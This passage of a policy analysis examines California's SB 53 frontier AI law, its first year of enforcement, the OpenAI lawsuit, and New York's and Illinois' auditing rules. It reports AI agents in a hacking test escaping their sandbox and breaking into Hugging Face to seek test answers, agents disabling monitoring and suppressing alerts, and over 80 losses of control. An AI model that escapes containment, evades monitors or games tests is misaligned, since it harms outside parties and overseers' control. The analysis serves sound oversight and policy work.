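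Singer, Bateman and colleagues see how to sort incident reports as another early choice, and conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Most of the sorting now happens before the state sees anything, because the developer decides whether an event fits the definition. The timing also depends on the developer, because the 15-day reporting period starts when the company "discovers" an incident, and the act does not define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to work out the meaning for themselves.

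A wider definition of a reportable incident would cover the kind of near misses that chemical plants have to investigate, but the state would then need someone to pick out the reports that matter. One method would be to grade incidents as minor, significant or major, as HSE does with offshore gas leaks. Developers could send a short notice of every escape and a full account of the worst ones.

An incident report can be short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether internal use was involved. LaRoche (2026) objects in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws of this kind do not prescribe what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. If a company deletes the logs of what an agent did, even a report filed quickly may not help anyone find the cause.

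### Who judges whether a company keeps its word

The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but it doesn't require any official to read a developer's framework, either before or after the developer uses it. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the Attorney General will depend on news reports, tips from employees and suspicion.

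SB 53 tries to encourage employees to report problems. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and reports it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. In a lawsuit, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

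But the protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who happened to notice that the safety team had skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a contractor is not covered at all. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) attributes the narrowing of the group to late amendments. The rules also permit disclosure without requiring it, whereas Braithwaite wanted to require compliance directors to speak up.

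### Breaking a promise and making a false statement

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so failing to follow it is itself a violation. The act separately bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large ones from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Honest statements are exempt only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances".

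Suppose the chatbot developer has promised to run the novice test before each release. It forgets the test for its June release, then announces that it has followed its framework all year. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it cannot excuse the missing test. It might excuse the announcement if the person who wrote it had relied on a signed checklist that turned out to be wrong. It would not excuse an honest announcement that nobody had checked, because a statement must be reasonable as well as made in good faith.

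Without an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, a developer that honestly judged a model safe could be penalized if new evidence proved it wrong, and cautious lawyers would cut informative details from its reports. The exception has a drawback, though. Experts disagree about how to measure these risks, so many optimistic statements could count as reasonable. To show that a statement was unreasonable, the Attorney General would probably need the company's internal records.

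The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in that much in about 17 and a half hours. If postponing a release would cost a developer $5 million, the largest fine for one violation would not make it wait, even if the Attorney General were certain to find out. But the act does not explain how to count violations. If each day of a forbidden release counted as a separate violation, 30 days could bring fines of up to $30 million. A company could also lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety rules.

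### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". It doesn't need anyone to accept the justification, whereas an offshore oil and gas operator in Britain needs the Health and Safety Executive's agreement before making a material change.

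A developer with a 10-point limit and a new model that scores 14 could therefore raise the limit to 15 and release the model on the same day. The developer would have to summarise the test result in its transparency report by the release, but readers might not learn for a month that the limit had changed. The developer would, however, have to justify the change publicly, which Chevron did not have to do when it lowered the alert level for the Richmond pipe. The rule might also not cover a change like Chevron's if the number were in an internal document that the published framework only referred to.

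### No minimum, no approval and no audit

The most basic objection to SB 53 is that the chatbot developer with a 10-point limit and its rival with a 30-point limit can both fully comply with it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the act as a "foundational but limited regulatory regime", although it scored the act against principles that include data stewardship, which a law on catastrophic risk need not cover.

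The defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to set a good minimum. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting the bill, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The company preferred disclosure to technical requirements, though it would rather have had a federal law. Companies that must obey the rules have an interest in keeping them flexible, but that does not make the argument wrong. To set a fixed limit on the novice test, a state official would also have to know whether 10 points was dangerous.

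That reply is less convincing as a defence of the lack of approval or audit. An official can ask a developer why it chose 30, or check whether it ran the test it promised, without knowing the right limit. SB 53 covers few enough companies for the state to do both, if it can hire people who understand the answers. Checking probably matters, as it seemed to for California's workplace injury programmes.

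Supporters also see the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", and the later Carnegie guide calls it a critical first step. SB 53 goes further than the earlier voluntary frameworks because a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework or skip awkward subjects. But the company chooses the tests, writes the summaries and decides which incidents qualify. This evidence will be weakest where a company has the most to hide, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether tougher rules are necessary.

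Wiener said in February 2026 that the law was too new to judge and would make a good national standard. He also expected audits to return under the next governor. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejects SB 53 as a national standard and quotes Newsom's verdict that it "does a little, not enough". Other critics think the law is already too burdensome and could hold back innovation.

In November 2026 a panel of four experts advising Newsom largely sided with those who wanted stronger rules. It recommended that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, and that independent bodies test models during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The panel also wanted developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection to cover contractors and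 former employees (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Legislators can propose bills on these points when they return on 7 December.

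## The first year of enforcing SB 53

By late November 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced no penalties under it. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Bonta sued over the break-in, but under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

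### The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which grades models by how dangerous their capabilities are. A high grade means the model could help someone do significant damage by hacking, especially on a large scale.

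Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. These should prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. The group interpreted the framework as requiring them for any model rated high for cyber risk, so it concluded that OpenAI had broken a promise that SB 53 makes binding.

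OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

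Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan, or updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason for doubt, but leading a benchmark shows only that a model is more autonomous than its rivals, and the model may still fall short of whatever level the framework refers to.

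### What a court would have to decide

If Bonta sued over the release, he would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 makes binding and that the safeguards were missing. The result would then depend on what the clause means and what the model could do.

| Meaning of the clause | Model had long-range autonomy | Model lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A high cyber grade is enough to require the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
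| The model must also have long-range autonomy | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right about both the framework's wording and the model's autonomy. But the state would normally have to prove its case, so on OpenAI's reading Bonta would need to do more than argue that the company had failed to rule out autonomy. That argument might be enough if the framework tells the company to assume the worst when it is unsure. The court might also have to decide whose judgement of autonomy counts. If the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's experts, a careful conclusion that later proved wrong might not be a breach.

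Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it. A framework is not a contract, though, and OpenAI could argue that nobody should pay a penalty for breaking an unclear rule. I think this argument is weak because OpenAI wrote the rule. If it succeeded, developers would gain from writing unclear frameworks. A strict reading would also have a drawback, because a developer could protect itself by promising less, like the chatbot developer that commits only to "appropriate" safeguards.

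The court would also have to decide whether the explanation in the safety report clarified the framework or changed it. If it stated what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing more to do. If it added a new condition, it was arguably a material modification, and SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification. OpenAI could have made that change openly and released the model the same day. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made much the same point when he called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company chooses its own plan and may change it, but must not break it or lie about it.

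A food inspector can usually tell whether a patty plant followed its plan by comparing the plan with the oven log. Deception and autonomy are much harder to measure than oven temperature, but OpenAI could at least have stated in its framework whether one condition or two triggered the safeguards.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By late November, it had taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have found no breach, or may have thought the evidence too weak for a first case. Either way, other developers still do not know whether an ambiguous clause will protect them.

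### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that the answers to the test might be there. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

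KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to notify the state of the incident, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is probably the natural reading of the law, but it leaves out another category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That category excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, and KQED noted that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment.

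OpenAI arguably had to report the break-in if the agents deceived the company while getting out. That case would be hard to win, because the state would also have to show that the event revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In this case the lack of a clear duty probably made little difference. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed. OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The lack of a duty matters more when there is no outside victim to report the incident. KQED pointed out that California makes hacked companies disclose data breaches to the public, but no law in force makes AI developers do the same when a model escapes.

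The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping. A company that monitors its agents poorly will discover and report fewer incidents.

A later event fits the reporting rule better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, whether the rule applied would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the event raised the risk of catastrophe. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed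 a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

### From the states' letter to the November lawsuit

Other states also acted early under their general powers. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August on behalf of several states. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a coalition letter demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way. Alabama, which had no equivalent of SB 53 to enforce, opened its own investigation that month under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

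Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and then, at the end of September, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. Some press accounts date the subpoena to October. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

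On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure that an incident mattered, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

In the state's investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had made this number public. It is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The incidents are losses of control that the company itself reported, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public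 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Some may have been minor. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could be misread as meaning 80 attacks on outsiders.

Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Reuters described it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

### Whether the lawsuit relies on SB 53

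The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not appear to seek SB 53's own penalties. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, and its introduction does not cite SB 53 either. Press accounts list the same two claims.

SB 53 could still enter the case through the first claim. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. The research organisation LawAI expects the state to use this route to enforce AB 2013, a California training-data disclosure law with no enforcement clause of its own. Bonta could similarly argue that a developer that broke its SB 53 framework had engaged in an unlawful business practice, though he would still have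 to prove the breach.

According to IBTimes UK, the claim rests on misleading statements about safety and on letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The first part largely overlaps with SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

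The phrase "internal policies" could refer to the Preparedness Framework, to unpublished rules or to both. Only a breach of the published framework would violate SB 53, but a company may put its most specific promises in documents the public never sees, as Chevron did with its alert level for the Richmond pipe.

The allegation about monitoring has some support. NPR reported that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But to show that OpenAI misled the public, the state will need to compare specific assurances with what OpenAI was doing at the time, because a company can defend a phrase like "robust monitoring" by pointing to whatever monitoring it had.

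### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the major laboratories had found. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since July, including through technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a system for identifying agents that act against instructions. He said the company would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

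Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also hacked into places they should not have. This may help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than the industry's, which could matter to the claim that its practices were unfair. It does not help with the claim about misleading statements, which depends on whether OpenAI's own assurances were true. It may even support Bonta's allegation that the attack was foreseeable, because other developers have identified the same danger.

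The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He also accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which, if proven, would bear on SB 53's narrow whistleblower protections. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

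### Why the state may have chosen general law

The reasons below are inferences from how the laws work and from what the state is asking for. Bonta's office may have had others.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta probably relied on general laws in his suit against OpenAI because they offer better remedies than SB 53, which provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its framework. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, including by adding monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order could make a developer wait even if the delay would cost it more than SB 53's maximum fine.

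Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the SB 53 maximum for a single violation. But the count could be far higher for misleading statements, because California courts have sometimes treated each person misled as a separate violation. If 100,000 customers had received a misleading assurance, the maximum under that approach would be $250 million for each defendant.

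General laws such as California's Unfair Competition Law are also easier to apply to the facts. SB 53's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their frameworks. An assurance that a test environment was secure might fall outside both if the danger was a break-in costing a few million dollars. SB 53 also excuses honest statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that a practice was likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant to.

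Bonta may have left SB 53 out of the suit partly because he lacked evidence. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, he would need records of what its staff had tested, decided and overruled, and he alleges that the company has withheld detailed information. A suit on broader grounds lets him seek those records through the court. He could then try to add an SB 53 claim if the records supported one.

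There may also have been a constitutional reason. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013 under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine transparency laws in general. A penalty case under SB 53 would give OpenAI a reason to raise the same objection. The rule against deceiving customers is less vulnerable to it, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial statements.

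SB 53 leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the nuisance claim, however, Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the claim goes to trial, a judge may therefore have to make the decision that the legislature left to companies. An order to install particular controls would then set a prescriptive standard for OpenAI that its rivals would not have to follow.

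### Other cases and the public record

Four days before the state sued, four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and asks for a court order. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies "have no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology". SB 53 requires developers of this size to publish a plan, but does not let private groups seek its penalties if the plan is poor. It is an open question whether they could use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce such a plan.

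In November 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws, including SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Such staff would be useful in the OpenAI case whichever law it rests on, because someone has to judge whether the company's monitoring matched its assurances.

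No later filing in the state's case was publicly known by late November. In his 22 November newsletter, the latest public development, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

There are no public figures yet on incidents reported under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals, and the Attorney General must publish a similar report on disclosures by covered employees. If the first incident total is close to zero, it will be hard to reconcile with the more than 80 losses of control at one company, unless the definition of a reportable incident excludes nearly all of them.

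## New York, Illinois and the use of outside auditors

California learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times only because the state's Attorney General investigated after a break-in. New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's requirement to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and each has added regular oversight that SB 53 lacks. New York is creating a state office to run its law from January 2027, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

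### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than the final law. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have stopped a developer from releasing a model it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

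The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not restrict model releases. It uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, and the frameworks it requires must cover the same ten subjects as California's.

A framework in California must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while one in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists this among the points legislators won in the negotiations. A chatbot developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" against biological risk would find it harder to argue that it had complied in New York than in California. But a developer could still comply in New York with a very lax limit,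 as long as it described that limit in detail.

New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an engineer reads logs on Monday morning that strongly suggest a model deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, the report is due by Thursday morning, even if the company's own inquiry will take a month. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which a company could take to mean the end of its inquiry. But New York's shorter deadline would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because both states define an incident in the same way.

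The new office sits in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers share its costs. It must review incident reports and, from 2028, send the governor and legislative leaders an annual summary. The office can make rules to carry out any part of the act. Under SB 53, California's disaster agency can make rules only to recognise equivalent federal requirements for incident reporting. The New York act suggests rules that would make developers send their frameworks to the office or supply more information after an incident. Requiring more information after an incident could fill the gap in investigations that LaRoche identified. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill, cited the office's broader authority as an advantage over California's law.

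A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The office does not have to read or accept the developer's framework, whereas in Britain an oil platform cannot run without an accepted safety case. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

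Under New York's law, a large developer that breaks its framework, makes a misleading statement or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. California's cap stays at $1 million for repeat violations. Even $3 million per violation is less than the $5 million that the developer in the earlier example would lose by postponing a release. New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* points out, so New York's office may hear less from people inside the companies.

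### What Illinois requires of the auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, it requires a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 and, starting a year later, to publish a framework and commission an audit.

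In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on what the auditor finds. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license or approve auditors, or limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. An auditor who signs a careless report would break the rule on auditing standards but face no fine under the act, because its penalties apply only to developers.

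The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The audit report must:

  * state whether the developer has "substantially complied";

  * describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and recommend how to improve compliance;

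  * assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework;

  * explain the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the required audit does not cover it directly. An auditor might still notice an unreported incident, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Yet the act lets developers follow a federal law instead only if that law's audits cover incident reporting.

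Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the developer can make it read them on company premises and restrict note-taking. The developer decides what to redact, though only to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The officials who enforce the law may therefore see little more of the report than the public does, at least until they sue.

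An unfavourable audit carries no penalty in itself, but it can show the Attorney General that the developer broke its framework, which is an offence. The developer must pay for the audit and faces a penalty if it doesn't commission one. This requirement addresses much of the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that SB 53 leaves the state to rely on news reports and tips.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
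|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
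| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Levi and colleagues see the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard. The text of the laws supports Crowell's view, at least for frontier models. Their definitions match almost word for word, and a developer that wrote one detailed framework, reported within 72 hours and hired an auditor would meet most of the three states' requirements. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research group at George Washington University, suspects that the states coordinated, with California supplying transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit.

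Illinois legislators clarified the bill's provisions on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. OpenAI endorsed the bill.

### Existence, compliance and adequacy

An auditor could check whether a plan exists, whether the company follows it, or whether it is any good. These checks need different skills. For the chatbot developer that promised to run its novice test before each release and keep to a 10-point limit, the second check is whether it did so, and the third is whether the test and the limit are adequate.

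An auditor needs only an afternoon to check that the plan exists, by reading the framework on the company's website and ticking off the ten subjects. A journalist could do the same, and many inspectors of California's injury prevention programmes did little more.

To check compliance, the auditor would look for a test report dated before the June release, compare the score with the limit, and ask who could have stopped the release and whether anyone overruled them. This takes access to the company and persistence more than scientific knowledge. In California's workplaces, this kind of checking seemed to reduce injuries, though the evidence was thin.

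Adequacy is much harder to audit. The auditor would have to answer three questions on which experts disagree: whether 10 points is a safe limit, whether the ability to plan an experiment on paper predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory, and whether the developer has missed a danger.

Illinois requires the first two checks but not the third. Its auditor assesses whether the company's internal controls are good enough to make it keep its promises, which is a form of meta-regulation. The auditor does not have to assess whether the promises are good enough to keep people safe, so the developer's rival with the 30-point limit could pass. The audit comes closest to judging whether the promises are adequate through the ban on misleading statements. If the developer announced that its model posed no biological risk, the auditor might have to decide whether that claim was reasonable.

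If the Illinois approach had applied to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether the disputed clause required the extra safeguards and, if it did, whether omitting them was a material deviation. The published report would have set out OpenAI's reasoning and the auditor's view of it, which is more than the public has now. But an annual audit might have come months after the release, and the auditor would have had to interpret an ambiguous clause written by OpenAI, its client.

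### California's voluntary verifiers and its register of auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, neither of which makes a developer hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them, so they could judge adequacy as well as compliance. The law expressly makes their use optional, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

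An early version of the bill, from March 2025, would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if they voluntarily had it certified by a recognised private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This was a stronger form of the legal credit Krawiec criticised, since a certificate would have protected a company even if the certifier had missed the danger. A later version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed in July, concerned a new state commission and AI safety standards. The final law contains neither the immunity nor the commission. Under it, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

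That gives a developer a modest reason to pay for an audit, because a good report might help in court, but also a reason to choose a lenient auditor. The law allows verifiers to charge the companies they assess but bars fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does. Verifiers must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but do not have to publish their findings about any model.

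The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses this term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Audits remain voluntary for developers. Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Illinois has no such process for disciplining auditors.

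The register's independence rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general ban on interests likely to impair their independence. An auditor could finish a lenient report and start negotiating for a job soon afterwards, unless the agency treated that as a breach of the general ban.

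| Law | Does the plan exist? | Does the company follow it? | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anyone can read it | Only the Attorney General can sue, with no routine check | Nobody has to check |
| RAISE Act | Anyone can read it, and the office may require a copy | Only the Attorney General can sue, with no routine check | Nobody has to check |
| SB 315 | Auditor checks yearly | Auditor checks yearly | Nobody has to check |
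| SB 813 | A verifier can check if the developer hires one | The same | The same |
| AB 1405 | Requires no audit | Sets rules for auditors who check this | Requires no audit |

### The Gujarat experiment

Coglianese and Lazer worried that auditors have a reason to be lenient when the firms they audit choose and pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant picked its own auditor and agreed on a price with them.

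Over two years, the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants and left the rest unchanged. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed group. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

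Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the reformed group reported higher pollution and were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was in fact over the limit. The plants they audited then cut their actual pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and most of the cut came from the worst polluters.

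Reported pollution rose after the reform while actual pollution fell. For example, a plant with a limit of 100 units might have emitted 150 while its auditor reported 95. If the reform led the auditor to report accurately and the plant to install a filter that cut emissions to 120, the reported figure would rise from 95 to 120 while actual emissions fell from 150 to 120. So if the first Illinois audits find no material deviations at any developer, the reason could be either good compliance or weak auditing.

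### How far the result carries over to AI

The Illinois rules on fees and financial interests address the most blatant conflicts, but not the one that the experiment removed. A developer cannot pay its auditor extra for a clean report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. This problem is worse when auditors have few potential clients. If only five companies need such audits and each pays the same fee, an auditor that serves all five loses a fifth of its income from them when one leaves.

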